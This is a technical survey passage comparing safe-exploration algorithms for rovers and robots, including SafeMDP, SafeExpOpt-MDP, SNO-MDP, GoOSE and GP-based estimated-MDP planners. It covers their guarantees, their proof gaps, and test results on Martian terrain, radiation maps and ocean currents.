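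The two readings give almost no information about the tilt at right angles to the line, where the standard deviation stays close to 0.89 m. Seed squares in a single straight row would therefore let the rover explore little more than that row. The theorem permits a seed of one square, but on this terrain the rover needs a seed that extends in two directions.

### What the theorem promises

Theorem 1 assumes a valid Lipschitz constant, a valid norm bound, noise within a known limit σ, and a connected, non-empty seed of safe states. If these assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent passes through during the whole run is safe, including those between readings.

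The second part of the theorem concerns completeness. Let R_ε(V) be the set of states that meet all three conditions when the agent knows g on V to within ε. Repeating this step from the seed S₀ until nothing changes gives R̄_ε(S₀), the largest region that the agent can enter and leave again with that accuracy. Let t* be the smallest integer with

t* / (β γ) ≥ C · |R̄₀(S₀)| / ε², where C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ²).

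Then at some round t₀ ≤ t*, again with probability at least 1 − δ, V contains all of R̄_ε(S₀) and nothing outside R̄₀(S₀).

The formula closely resembles SafeOpt's, and β, γ and C mean the same in both. The difference is that |R̄₀(S₀)| now counts only the states that the agent could safely visit and leave if its readings were perfect, which excludes squares below a one-way drop. A smaller ε brings R̄_ε(S₀) closer to R̄₀(S₀) but again raises the bound.

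As with SafeOpt, the bound is far too large for planning. For 1,000 states, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 46,000. β and γ never fall as t grows, so even their values in the earlier example with ten readings (146,500 and 5) put t* above 30 billion. The theorem also covers only the number of readings, not the number of moves. A shortest path visits no state twice, so each drive takes fewer moves than there are certified states, but it can still take thousands.

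The region R̄_ε(S₀) depends on L, as it did for SafeOpt, but setting L too high is more harmful here because one uncertified square can block the only way back from a whole area. The agent is then not allowed to enter any of that area.

### The test on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of Mars with a resolution of one metre, made from images taken by the orbiting HiRISE camera. They modelled the rover on the Mars Science Laboratory, which can drive 20 m before it can receive new instructions from Earth, so it has to assess the ground ahead without human help. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, and they set the limit at 25°.

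The test area measured 120 by 70 m. The rover started on fairly flat ground at the top centre of the map. The top right corner had a hill too steep to climb, and the bottom right had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Each square of the map was 1 m wide, compared with 20 m in Moldovan and Abbeel's work, and the GP worked on the rougher data without any smoothing.

The experiment compared SafeMDP with three versions of it that each lacked one part, and with a rover that moved at random. Each strategy ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe move.

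| Strategy | Respects the slope limit | Requires a way back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | yes | yes | explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| No expanders | yes | yes | stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| No return condition | yes | no | soon had no safe path to its next target |
| No slope limit | no | yes | crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
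| Random moves | no | no | attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

Checking for a way back is not enough by itself. The version without a slope limit checked that it could return, but it relied on a list of possible moves in which every square is accessible from its neighbours, so it treated the crater as harmless. The version without a return condition accepted only moves it classified as safe, but these led it to a place from which it had no safe way to continue.

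The version without expanders measured the most uncertain safe move, as in Schreiter et al. It was as safe as SafeMDP but far slower, because measuring many of the uncertain moves gives little information about the ground beyond the certified set. SafeMDP left out some safe ground near the crater, where the GP would have needed more readings.

These comparisons show that each part of SafeMDP was necessary on this terrain, but they are weaker evidence of how it compares with other methods. Another reviewer of Turchetta and colleagues' paper pointed out that the tests do not include Moldovan and Abbeel's method, although both papers use the same setting. The reviewer also objected that the submitted paper claimed a "vastly reduced computational cost" without measuring it. The published version claims only a reduction, still without measurements.

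The GP settings are a more serious concern. Turchetta and colleagues write that with one-metre squares they had to tune the settings to make the rover both safe and able to explore. They expect that more cautious settings would also have worked with a finer map. A third reviewer asked how to choose the length scale and noise level before knowing the terrain, and how much the rover's safety depended on them. The paper reports no tests of other settings. The safe run is therefore evidence about a well-tuned GP, and an operator on unfamiliar ground could not be sure that the GP was well tuned.

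### Why the theorem does not cover this run

The rover experiment used a different rule for certifying moves from the one in the theorem. Following a recommendation by Sui and colleagues, the rover accepted a move when the lower end of that move's own GP interval was above the threshold, and it used L only to pick expanders. It also kept β fixed at 2, far below the value the theorem requires.

Using a constant β is enough on its own to remove the joint safety guarantee. With the proven β, certifying by the intervals would still be safe, for the same reason as in the version of SafeOpt without L, but completeness would remain unproven. The completeness proof takes a state in V whose interval is narrower than ε and uses L to certify its neighbours, and this step has no counterpart when each move depends on its own GP interval. If the value of L used for the expanders is too high, SafeMDP may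 also find no expanders and stop when it could still expand the safe set.

The proof that a path always exists does not cover the run either. It holds for any certification rule under which the certified set never shrinks. SafeMDP ensures this in the theorem by intersecting the intervals, but in the test it used each round's GP interval directly. An unlucky reading could therefore have removed a move from the certified set and left the rover without a certified route home.

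## Earning reward while the safe region is still being learned

SafeMDP maps where an agent can go but does not take into account the reward available there. The operators of a Mars rover mainly want photographs and samples, and safety only limits how the rover may get them. Wachi and colleagues describe how the rover usually sends home panoramic images at the end of each Martian day, after which people on Earth identify scientific targets and hazards and plan a drive, typically shorter than 100 metres.

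A rover that does this alone has to divide its steps among three activities. It can learn about safety by taking readings at the edge of the certified region, learn about reward by visiting certified squares it does not know well, or stay where it already knows the reward is high. A step used for one of these often does not help with the other two.

Three algorithms divide their steps among these activities differently. SafeExpOpt-MDP, from the 2018 paper, balances all three at every step. SNO-MDP maps the safe region first, then pursues reward. GoOSE starts from a goal and checks safety only where the goal requires it.

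### Safe, unsafe and uncertain squares

SafeExpOpt-MDP works in the same setting as SafeMDP, with known moves that always succeed, but the reward of each square is also unknown, and a second GP estimates it. The agent maximises the discounted sum of rewards, so later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%.

At every step, the algorithm sorts the squares into three classes. The *safe* class is the set that SafeMDP would let the agent enter: certified, reachable and returnable. The *unsafe* class contains every square s for which some square s′ satisfies

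u(s′) + L · d(s, s′) ≤ h,

where u(s′) is the upper bound on g(s′). This is the certification rule turned round. If the slope changes by at most 2° per metre and the GP is confident that some square slopes at least 33°, then every square within three metres slopes at least 27°, and the rover can rule them all out. All remaining squares are *uncertain*.

The unsafe class also includes any certified square from which the agent cannot yet return. In the earlier ledge example, square F below the drop was certified, but its way out led through the uncertified square E. SafeExpOpt-MDP would therefore classify F as unsafe until E is certified. This is a problem if the only reward is at F, because the algorithm then assigns no value to the readings on the ledge that would open the route.

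### An optimistic and a pessimistic plan

The algorithm next solves two MDPs that differ only in how they treat the uncertain squares. The *optimistic MDP* lets the agent enter them, and the *pessimistic MDP* forbids it. For each safe square that the agent could move to next, this gives two values: Ĵ, the reward to expect from there if all uncertain squares turn out to be safe, and J̄, the reward to expect if none of them do. The agent moves to the safe square with the largest

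ηĴ + (1 − η)J̄ = J̄ + η(Ĵ − J̄),

where η is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user picks. The difference Ĵ − J̄ measures how much the agent could gain if it managed to certify more ground. It is large next to uncertain squares that might lead to high reward, and zero next to uncertain squares that lead to nothing.

Suppose the agent can move to square A, with J̄ = 4 and Ĵ = 4.2, or to square B, with J̄ = 3 and Ĵ = 6. At η = 0.5, A scores 4.1 and B scores 4.5, so the agent goes to B and gives up some reward it could count on. At η = 0.2, A scores 4.04 and B scores 3.6, so it goes to A. The agent switches from A to B when η rises above about 0.36.

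Both plans account for uncertainty about the reward by adding a bonus to the estimated reward of little-known squares. Moldovan and Abbeel's earlier agent also maximised reward plus such a bonus, subject to their condition on returning home. Their bonus applied to any poorly known move, whereas in SafeExpOpt-MDP the incentive to learn about safety depends on the reward that might lie beyond the known safe region.

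The algorithm never plans a reading specifically to determine whether a particular square is safe. It draws the agent towards promising uncertain ground and relies on the readings the agent takes there. If those readings cannot determine whether the ground is safe, the agent may get stuck. Suppose B borders ground that no reading from the safe squares could certify as safe or rule out. Then Ĵ stays at 6, and at η = 0.5 the agent keeps choosing B, although it would do better at A. If η is low, the agent may instead settle at A and never discover that the ground beyond B was safe and rich in reward.

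### What the 2018 paper proves

The safety guarantee applies to each state separately. It follows from the same certification rule as in SafeMDP, and its probability depends on the interval width the user picks. The paper does not combine these probabilities into a guarantee for the whole run.

The theorem on reward concerns the blended objective. Let V̂* and V̄* be the best values that any policy could achieve in the optimistic and the pessimistic MDP. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all but the first m steps,

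0 ≤ (ηĴ + (1 − η)J̄) − (ηV̂* + (1 − η)V̄*) ≤ ε.

The score the algorithm calculates is therefore close to the score it would calculate if it knew the rewards, but this does not guarantee that the agent earns nearly as much as it could. In the example where B's surroundings stay uncertain forever, the theorem can hold while the agent keeps making the worse choice, because V̂* includes reward from areas the agent will never enter.

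The number m can also be very large. For ordinary reward learning with the bonus used in the experiments, Wachi and colleagues quote a bound proportional to the number of squares, the number of actions and the sixth power of the planning horizon. With 900 squares, five actions and a horizon of ten steps, the product is 4.5 billion, before constants and a logarithm. They call their result asymptotic and leave finite-time rates to future work.

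### Results on grids and on Mars

The first experiment used 100 random grids of 30 by 30 squares, with 100 steps on each and η = 0.5. The other two used Martian terrain with a slope limit of 25°. One map covered 40 by 30 metres in one-metre squares, and the other covered 1.75 by 1.75 kilometres around Holden Crater in 25-metre squares. On both maps, the rover earned a reward of 1 for each step inside a region of scientific interest and 0 elsewhere.

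| Method | Grids: reward | Grids: explored | First Mars map: reward | Second Mars map: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.774 ± 0.183 | 7.4% | 36 | 67 |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 0.740 ± 0.213 | 8.6% | 29 | 45 |
| SafeMDP | 0.701 ± 0.248 | 10.6% | 5 | 0 |
| Safety known | 0.841 ± 0.089 | – | 48 | 78 |
| Safety and reward known | 1.000 | – | 63 | 458 |

SafeExpOpt-MDP earned the most reward of the three learning methods in every test and explored the least. On the grids, however, the spreads in reward are much larger than the differences between methods. If the spreads are standard deviations over 100 independent runs, the lead over Moldovan and Abbeel's method is only about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The lead over SafeMDP is about 2.4 standard errors. Comparing the methods grid by grid might give a clearer answer, but the paper doesn't do this,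 and it gives no spreads for the Mars results.

SafeMDP is also a weak baseline here because it is not designed to earn reward. Its score of 0 at Holden Crater means only that it had not entered the region of interest while mapping.

The two rows for agents with extra knowledge separate the loss from not knowing which squares were safe from the loss from not knowing the rewards. At Holden Crater, an agent that knew which squares were safe earned 78, only 11 more than SafeExpOpt-MDP, whereas one that also knew the rewards earned 458. Nearly all of the shortfall came from not knowing where the region of interest was. Until the rover saw a reward, all directions looked equally good, so it moved at random. On the first Mars map, the shortfall of 27 was split more evenly, with 12 from not knowing which squares were safe and 15 from not knowing the rewards.

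### Mapping first, then optimising

Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, learn the safe region and earn reward in separate phases. They state in their talk slides that the 2018 method has no guarantee of optimality. Their new algorithm, SNO-MDP ("safe near-optimal"), is meant to provide one.

In the first phase, SNO-MDP expands the certified region much as SafeMDP does, by driving to the expander with the widest interval. It records the reward along the way but does not seek it. The second phase begins when the intervals of all expanders are narrow enough. The certified region is then fixed, so the agent only has to stay inside it to be safe and can otherwise treat the task as an ordinary reward problem. It plans as though each square's reward were at the upper end of its reward interval. The agent either collects the high reward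 it planned for or finds that a square's reward is lower, in which case the interval narrows and the plan changes.

The order is the same as in StageOpt, but here the agent has to travel between measurements. The bound on the first phase therefore covers moves as well as measurements. It has the same form as SafeMDP's bound, multiplied by D, the number of moves in the longest trip between two squares.

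The main theorem says that, with high probability, after the first t* steps the agent's policy is worth at least

V* − V_max · (Δ + Σ / R_max).

V* is the best value achievable within the largest region that the agent can safely learn, so the agent is not penalized for missing reward on a safe island outside that region. R_max is the highest possible reward per step, and V_max is the highest possible discounted total reward. Δ is the allowed probability of a safety failure, and Σ bounds the remaining uncertainty about the reward of a square.

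The first part of the loss does not shrink with more data. With a discount factor of 0.99, V_max is 100 times R_max, so Δ = 0.05 gives a loss equal to five steps at the highest reward. The theorem also excludes the reward that the agent forgoes during the first t* steps, and those steps may take up most of a mission.

Two steps of the proof need repair. The first sets the width of the intervals. Wachi and Sui take their width factor from a theorem of Chowdhury and Gopalan, but they use the square root of the factor it gives. In the earlier numerical example, this reduces b from 5.1 to about 2.3, and the theorem does not support an interval that narrow. Using the full width restores the safety guarantee but slows exploration.

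The second problem is harder to fix. The proof requires the reward uncertainty to be at most Σ at every certified square, but the result it cites limits only the total uncertainty at the squares the agent has measured. The first phase picks its targets for what they reveal about safety, so a certified square away from its routes may have no reward readings near it when the second phase begins. Proofs for optimistic learners usually handle this by showing that an agent can visit poorly known squares only a limited number of times before it knows them well. A similar argument would probably work here, but it would allow for more than t* bad steps.

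### Stopping the mapping early

Mapping the whole region is wasteful if the agent already knows enough to earn high reward. Wachi and Sui therefore add a rule called ES² (early stopping of exploration of safety). The rule uses an imaginary MDP containing all squares that are safe or could still turn out to be. This MDP assigns each certified square the lower end of its reward interval and each uncertain square the upper end, which makes leaving the certified region look as attractive as the data allow. If the best plan from every certified square still stays inside the certified region, further mapping cannot increase the agent's reward, and the agent moves on to the second phase.

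Suppose the certified region is a single square where the agent can stay and earn at least 0.6 per step. Next to it is a square whose safety is uncertain, where the agent could earn up to 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth at least 6 in total and the other square up to 10, so the agent continues to explore. If new readings lower the upper bound on the other square's reward to 0.55, that square is worth at most 5.5, and the agent can stop exploring without having learned whether it is safe.

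ES² keeps a near-optimality guarantee of the same form, but Σ now depends on when the agent stops. Stopping earlier weakens the guarantee, and the theorem does not bound when the stopping rule will take effect.

Because ES² assumes that every uncertain square will prove safe, it can keep the agent exploring in pursuit of unlikely prospects. A more practical version, P-ES², uses the GP's probability p that a square is safe. In its imaginary MDP, a move to that square succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends all reward for good. In the example with a possible reward of 1 per step, take p = 0.9. Entering the uncertain square once and then returning is worth

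0.9 · (1 + 0.9 · 6) = 5.76,

which is less than the 6 for staying. Remaining there is worth even less, since the plan runs the same risk again on every step. P-ES² therefore stops exploring, although the square is probably safe and could be worth 10. This is too pessimistic about what exploration costs. A real agent would take readings from the certified square first, and if the other square turned out to be unsafe, it would lose only the time spent on those readings. Wachi and Sui have no proof of near-optimality for P-ES².

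It nevertheless did best in their experiments, which used the 40 by 30 metre Mars map from 2018 with a random but smooth reward. They divided each agent's total reward by that of an agent with full information.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

None of the agents took an unsafe action. SNO-MDP without early stopping (fourth row) has the strongest theoretical support, but it earned less than SafeExpOpt-MDP, which has no guarantee on reward. The total includes reward earned during the mapping, which the theorem doesn't cover. Wachi and Sui also plotted reward over time on synthetic 20 by 20 grids, where SNO-MDP reached the best possible reward once it had switched to the second phase. SafeExpOpt-MDP sometimes remained at a local optimum because it had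 not expanded the safe region far enough, which can happen because its weight η is fixed.

### The same order without a Gaussian process

The time to update a GP grows with the cube of the number of readings, which is a burden for a rover's onboard computer. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps the two phases of SNO-MDP but replaces the GP with a weighted average of the readings within a fixed radius r of each square. A new reading changes the averages of only a few nearby squares, so an update takes the same short time no matter how many readings came before.

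CoLSafe-MDP assumes a known Lipschitz constant L but needs no bound on the RKHS norm. It averages readings taken up to a distance r away, and the error of each average is at most L · r plus a noise term. More readings shrink the noise term but not L · r, because the true value can change by that much over a distance r. This limits the guarantee on reward. In the experiments L was 0.08, r was 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so the theorem can at best guarantee a total discounted reward within 16 of the optimum. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 100.

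The method avoids one weakness of SNO-MDP's proof because its first phase continues until the intervals are narrow at every certified square, not only at the expanders, and the agent receives reward and safety readings together. However, the paper does not prove that the certified region grows to cover everything within reach, so its guarantee is best read as relative to the region the agent has certified.

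On Martian terrain with a limit of 29°, CoLSafe-MDP finished its first phase in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP with ES². CoLSafe-MDP reached a mean reward of 0.981 with no violations, while SNO-MDP with ES² reached 0.567 with one violation. SNO-MDP had no violations in 2020, but this depended on its settings. Murali and colleagues report that they had to choose different settings from the published ones to reproduce SNO-MDP's results.

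The comparison of explored area is less reliable. The results table lists 1,979 certified states for CoLSafe-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP, but a 40-by-40 grid has only 1,600 squares, and a sixth of them were unsafe. A larger certified area is also not an advantage in itself here, because ES² is designed to avoid mapping ground that the agent does not need. CoLSafe-MDP uses less computation than SNO-MDP but takes more steps to expand the region, so it suits a simulation better than a rover with worn wheels.

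### Letting the goal direct the exploration

In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) criticise methods that map the safe region first for learning about the safety of decisions nobody will want to make, and SafeExpOpt-MDP for not actively learning about the safety constraint. Their algorithm, GoOSE ("goal-oriented safe exploration"), is an add-on for an ordinary learner that does not account for safety.

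The learner proposes a decision, such as a square to visit or a setting to test. If the decision is already certified as safe, the agent carries it out. If not, GoOSE takes safe measurements relevant to the proposal until it can either certify the decision or show that it can't be certified. If it can't be certified, GoOSE rules it out and the learner proposes another.

To choose these readings, GoOSE ranks the uncertain squares by a priority, such as how short the path from each one to the proposed square looks. It picks the highest-ranked square that a single reading inside the certified set could certify, and takes that reading at the most uncertain certified square that could work. Suppose a rover has certified a block of 20 by 20 squares and wants to reach a rock to the east. SafeMDP would take readings all the way round the block's edge, which has 76 squares, while GoOSE would start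 with the eastern side. If every square has the same priority, GoOSE chooses its readings as SafeMDP does.

GoOSE also has an optimistic set, but its definition differs from that of SafeExpOpt-MDP in a way that prevents the agent from getting stuck. An uncertain square x stays on the list only if

u(z) − L · d(x, z) − ε ≥ h

holds for some square z that is itself certified or still on the list. The user-chosen accuracy ε makes the difference. Once the agent knows the certified squares to within ε, any square that passes this test also passes the ordinary certification rule, because the lower bound at z is at most ε below the upper bound. No square can then remain uncertain for ever. In the example with squares A and B, the ground beyond B would drop off the list, and the agent would go to A.

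GoOSE also certifies ground faster than SafeMDP, because within each round it repeats the extension of the certified set until nothing changes.

The theorem gives a joint safety guarantee and a worst-case number of safety readings of the same form as SafeMDP's. GoOSE needs that many readings only if the learner's proposals require them. By a corollary, the agent carries out the same decisions the learner would have made if it had been given the safe region at the start. GP-UCB would therefore keep its guarantee of finding good settings, apart from the extra safety readings. Turchetta and colleagues state the corollary for any deterministic learner, but it requires one whose choice does not depend on the options it rejects. GP-UCB meets this condition because removing lower-scoring options does not change which one scores highest, but a learner that always tested the middle of the available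 range would not, because removing options can shift the middle.

The tests compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on functions drawn from a GP, with GP-UCB as the learner. GoOSE approached the best reachable value faster, and its lead was greater in two dimensions than in one. This fits the explanation. An interval has only two ends to explore, while a two-dimensional region has a long border that is mostly irrelevant to the optimum.

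For agents that move, the task was to find a safe path to a given square. The Mars test used 64 start-goal pairs on maps from 16 locations, each map measuring 100 to 150 ten-metre squares to a side. Before each run, 1,000 noisy readings from random places helped to set the GP's length scale and variance, as satellite images might on a real mission. This is more realistic than the hand-tuning in the SafeMDP experiment. The results are given as percentages of SafeMDP's figures.

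| Quantity | GoOSE | SafeExpOpt-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Readings before the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest readings and the least computation, but SafeExpOpt-MDP travelled only about one-eighteenth as far. SafeExpOpt-MDP avoids detours because its objective penalizes each move, whereas GoOSE in this version ignores the distance to its next reading. Turchetta and colleagues suggest giving distant squares lower priority, but did not test this. SafeExpOpt-MDP may also fail to find a path where one exists, while GoOSE eventually finds the shortest path within the region it can learn. As in the SafeMDP experiment, the agents used GP intervals with a constant width to certify moves, so these runs test the method but not the theorem.

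### When each order is cheaper

Mapping the safe region first is worthwhile when the agent will use the map for a long time. Suppose that one agent earns 0.3 per step while it maps for 500 steps and 0.9 per step afterwards, and that another, which mixes mapping with pursuing reward, earns 0.6 per step throughout. Both have earned 600 after 1,000 steps, so the first agent is behind on any shorter mission and ahead on any longer one. A strong preference for early reward also favors mixing. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its value, so rewards after a long mapping phase can rarely make up for those the agent gave up at the start.

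A complete map is also still useful when the goal changes. If scientists will send the rover to a dozen places they have not yet chosen, the ground it certifies on one side of the region may be useful later. The same reasoning applies when the search is over a small set of options. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also maps first, but it maps targets for a policy's total reward and total cost instead of squares. Its method repeatedly tests the most uncertain target it considers safe until all intervals are narrower than a set tolerance, before looking for the target with the highest reward.

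GoOSE is more efficient than mapping the whole safe region when someone can name a goal, readings are hard to obtain and most of the safe region has nothing to do with the goal. Its advantage shrinks if the way is blocked. If a long ridge lies between the rover and the rock, GoOSE may have to examine the whole ridge before it finds a pass or stops searching, and in the worst case it takes as many readings as a full map. Its advantage also shrinks if the learner keeps proposing unsafe squares, because GoOSE has to investigate each one.

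SafeExpOpt-MDP suits a short mission limited more by driving than by computing. Its weakness matters least on open ground where readings taken along the way show whether most of the terrain is safe. Where safe routes are narrow and the agent has to search for them, it may stop in front of one and earn little reward for the rest of the run.

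## Planning with uncertain moves and unknown dynamics

SafeMDP and the reward-seeking algorithms that build on it assume that every move succeeds. On loose sand, a rover may slip into the square beside the one it was heading for, so that square has to be safe too. If the agent knows the probability of each slip, it can plan for slips. If it doesn't know how the rover responds to its actions, it has to learn that as well, and small errors in the predicted position can add up over a long plan.

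In *Markov Decision Processes with Unknown State Feature Values for Safe Exploration using Gaussian Processes*, Budd and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that has a map and knows the probability of each outcome of each move. It does not know the values of a feature such as radiation or steepness, which it can sense only on arrival. Stephens, Budd and colleagues (2024) extended the method in *Planning under uncertainty for safe robot exploration using Gaussian process prediction*, tested it at a larger scale and added a version for robots without a map.

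### One model for slips and hazards

The method builds a single MDP, the *estimated MDP*, from the map and the GP. It divides the possible values of the feature into intervals. In the simplest case there are two, safe and unsafe. A state of the estimated MDP is a pair (v, I) of a place v and an interval I, and each move has the transition probability

P(next state is (v′, I′)) = P(the move ends at v′) · P(the value at v′ lies in I′, given the data).

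The first factor comes from the known slip probabilities and the second from the GP.

Suppose a robot heading for place B arrives there with probability 0.9 and slips into place C with probability 0.1. Under the GP, B is unsafe with probability 0.01 and C with probability 0.2. The move has four outcomes: B and safe (0.891), B and unsafe (0.009), C and safe (0.08), and C and unsafe (0.02). The total risk is 0.029, and more than two-thirds of it comes from C, although the robot ends up there only a tenth of the time.

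With these probabilities, a standard MDP solver can find the policy most likely to reach a target without entering an unsafe state. If several policies are equally safe, it picks the one with the lowest expected cost.

Requiring a given probability of safety has the same effect as setting the width factor b. Under the GP, a single place is safe with probability at least 0.99 when μ − 2.33σ ≥ h, so b is 2.33. If a route crosses five new places with equal risks, each must be safe with probability 0.998 to keep the whole route at 0.99, which corresponds to b ≈ 2.88. The robot is therefore more careful about each place on a longer route.

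The first factor may also depend on the feature itself. For example, an ocean current can be dangerous and also push a vehicle off course. The method then averages the outcome probabilities over each interval of current speeds. This is less cautious than its treatment of safety, where an interval counts as unsafe if any value in it is unsafe. If the chance of drifting off course rises evenly from 0 to 0.4 across an interval, the model uses 0.2 throughout, half the true value at the upper end.

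### Choosing the next target

SafeMDP considers new states only one move beyond the region it has explored. Stephens and colleagues let the robot choose targets several moves away. The algorithm lists the unvisited places that are probably safe and whose variance is still above a tolerance, and sorts them from most to least uncertain. It then takes the first few, eight in the radiation tests, and calculates two probabilities for each:

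- p_reach is the probability that the robot gets there without entering an unsafe state.
- p_return is the probability that it then gets back safely to a place it has already visited, assuming that the target itself is safe.

The algorithm discards a target if either probability is below a threshold p_min, and gives each of the others the score

variance · cost^(−γ₁) · (p_reach · p_return − p_min²)^γ₂.

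Here the cost is the expected cost of reaching the target, and the user picks the weights γ₁ and γ₂. The robot heads for the target with the highest score. If all eight candidates fail, the algorithm tries the next eight, and exploration ends when none remain.

The main radiation tests use p_min = 0.99, γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0.8. For example, suppose that one target has a variance of 0.5, lies 4 m away and has both probabilities at 0.998, while a second has a variance of 0.8, lies 10 m away and has both probabilities at 0.992. A rule based on variance alone would choose the second, but with these settings the first scores nearly five times as high because it is closer and has a larger safety margin.

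The score only compares targets within the same batch of eight, so a target ranked ninth by variance cannot be chosen if any of the first eight passes, even if it is right next to the robot.

On the way to its target, the robot takes a reading at each place it enters, updates the GP and recalculates its chance of reaching the target safely. If this chance falls below p_min, it chooses a new target. A slip or a bad reading may also leave it where no target meets this threshold. The run then ends, which is acceptable for a rover that can stand still but not for a vehicle that keeps drifting.

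### What the threshold covers

SafeMDP's theorem limits the risk of a whole run, whereas the threshold p_min applies to a single choice of target, so the risks add up over a run. Stephens and colleagues warn that p_min is not comparable with the share of runs that end safely.

The probabilities also depend on the GP. Stephens and colleagues make the usual assumptions of a bounded RKHS norm and Lipschitz continuity, but their algorithm uses neither the norm bound nor the Lipschitz constant, and treats the GP's normal distributions as correct. They give no theorem that turns these probabilities into a guarantee for one fixed terrain, or that shows the robot will explore everything within reach. The method's safety is therefore an estimate whose accuracy depends on the GP's.

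### Twenty chances to slip into one cell

*Situated Decision-Making in Uncertain Environments* (Budd, 2025) distinguishes *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is randomness that more data cannot remove, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which is the agent's lack of knowledge. Slips are aleatoric, and the safety of an unvisited cell is epistemic. The estimated MDP multiplies the two kinds of probability, which is correct for one move but can be wrong for a sequence of moves.

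Suppose a route of 20 moves runs alongside a cell X. Each move slips into X with probability 0.1, after which the robot returns to its route if X was safe. X is unsafe with probability 0.2. The risk on each move is then 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.02. If the moves were independent, the risk over the whole route would be

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

But X is either safe throughout or unsafe throughout. The robot slips at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%, and this does harm only if X is unsafe, so the true risk is

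0.2 · 0.88 ≈ 18%.

For a route of 100 moves, the first calculation gives a risk of 87%, but the true risk cannot exceed 20%. The first calculation would be right only if each move could slip into a different cell and each cell's safety were independent of the others'.

Planning with the estimated MDP amounts to the first calculation, because the data stay fixed while the robot plans and each imagined arrival at X draws a new value from the same GP distribution. With p_min = 0.8, the robot would reject this route, although its true chance of staying safe on it is 82%.

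The estimated MDP also ignores correlation between cells. If two cells each have a 10% chance of being unsafe, the MDP gives a 19% risk for a route through both. The true risk is 10% if the cells are always safe or unsafe together, and it cannot exceed 20%. Ignoring correlation can therefore greatly exaggerate a plan's risk, but it rarely understates it when the individual risks are small. The more serious danger is that the GP's risk estimates for individual cells are too low.

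*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Single-Episode Missions in Partially Unknown Environments* (Budd, Duckworth and colleagues) avoids the error by including the history of readings in the planning state. If the robot enters X safely in a simulated journey, X stays safe for the rest of that journey. A planner can achieve the same effect by sampling a complete map of the unknown feature from the GP and keeping it for one simulated journey. In the example, X is unsafe on 20% of these maps and the robot enters it on 88% of the journeys across them, which gives the correct 18% chance of entering X when it is unsafe. The paper proves that this method gives every sequence of events the same probability as updating the GP after each simulated reading.

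Their planner cannot directly replace the estimated MDP, because it minimizes the expected cost of reaching a goal and does not enforce a safety limit. It also needs more computation. Stephens and colleagues plan less far ahead to save time, and argue that looking further ahead is of little use when the model of an unexplored area is inaccurate. Replanning corrects part of the error. Once the robot has entered X and found it safe, the updated GP assigns X a much lower risk, which is then used in the next plan.

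### Tests with gamma radiation

The 2020 experiments used gamma-radiation readings collected by a wheeled robot at the University of Lancaster's neutron laboratory. According to RAIN Hub, a British research programme on robots for nuclear sites, a GP trained on about a third of the readings, chosen by the algorithm, predicted radiation about as well as one trained on the full data set. In simulations based on the same data, the robot estimated the radiation at every reachable safe place with a standard deviation of at most 3 counts per second. It needed 52% of the time and 44% of the readings that an existing algorithm did. These figures measure efficiency and do not show how often the robot would break the limit at other sites.

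Stephens and colleagues ran a larger comparison with SafeMDP on maps of a reactor room and a research mine. They generated 20 radiation layouts for each site and ran each algorithm ten times per layout, for 400 runs each. The two algorithms explored about the same share of the safe region and learned equally accurate models, but the new one travelled much less. On layouts where most of the area was safe, it travelled about a fifth as much as SafeMDP.

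The GP predicted the logarithm of the radiation level because radiation can vary by several orders of magnitude within a room and because a typical sensor's error is a percentage of the reading. On a logarithmic scale, an error of 3% is about 0.03 at every level, which fits the GP's assumption of constant noise. Without the logarithm, the robot broke the limit significantly more often.

Safety also depended on the kernel's length scale, which the user has to choose. At 1.5 m, almost all runs explored less than 20% of the safe region. At 2.5 m, the robot explored much more but broke the limit in 3.25% of runs. At 2.0 m, the paper reports a violation rate of 0.5% in its test of length scales but no violations in its comparison with SafeMDP, although both used the same number of runs.

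Some layouts were difficult at any reasonable setting. In one, the robot started right beside an unsafe area and could hardly move. In another, it had to approach a source before turning a corner into the rest of the map. Most runs got around the corner and explored about 80% of the safe region, but some explored less than 10%, probably because a few readings that were high by chance made the way ahead look too dangerous.

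### Tests with ocean currents

Moves always succeeded in the radiation tests, so the evidence on uncertain moves comes from a simulated underwater vehicle in three areas off Norway, Guernsey and the Faroe Islands, each about 43 by 37 km. The vehicle dived, travelled towards a cell two cells away and surfaced there or in a neighbouring cell, depending on the current.

Water no deeper than 10 m was unsafe, and the vehicle had the depth of every cell in advance. A deeper cell was also unsafe if its current could carry the vehicle into shallow water before it dived again. The vehicle had to measure the current to detect this. To estimate the outcome probabilities, Stephens and colleagues divided the currents into nine intervals and ran 2,000 simulated dives for each.

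With p_min = 0.95, the vehicle entered no unsafe cell in 30 runs. This is encouraging, but a true failure rate as high as 9% per run could plausibly produce 30 clean runs. The areas were also fairly easy, since 83% to 90% of the cells had no unsafe neighbour and were always safe. Off Norway, the best runs identified about 93% of the safe cells. The remaining corner lay beyond a narrow channel with cells of unknown safety on both sides, and none of these runs got through. The experiments included no comparison with another method, because SafeMDP cannot handle uncertain moves.

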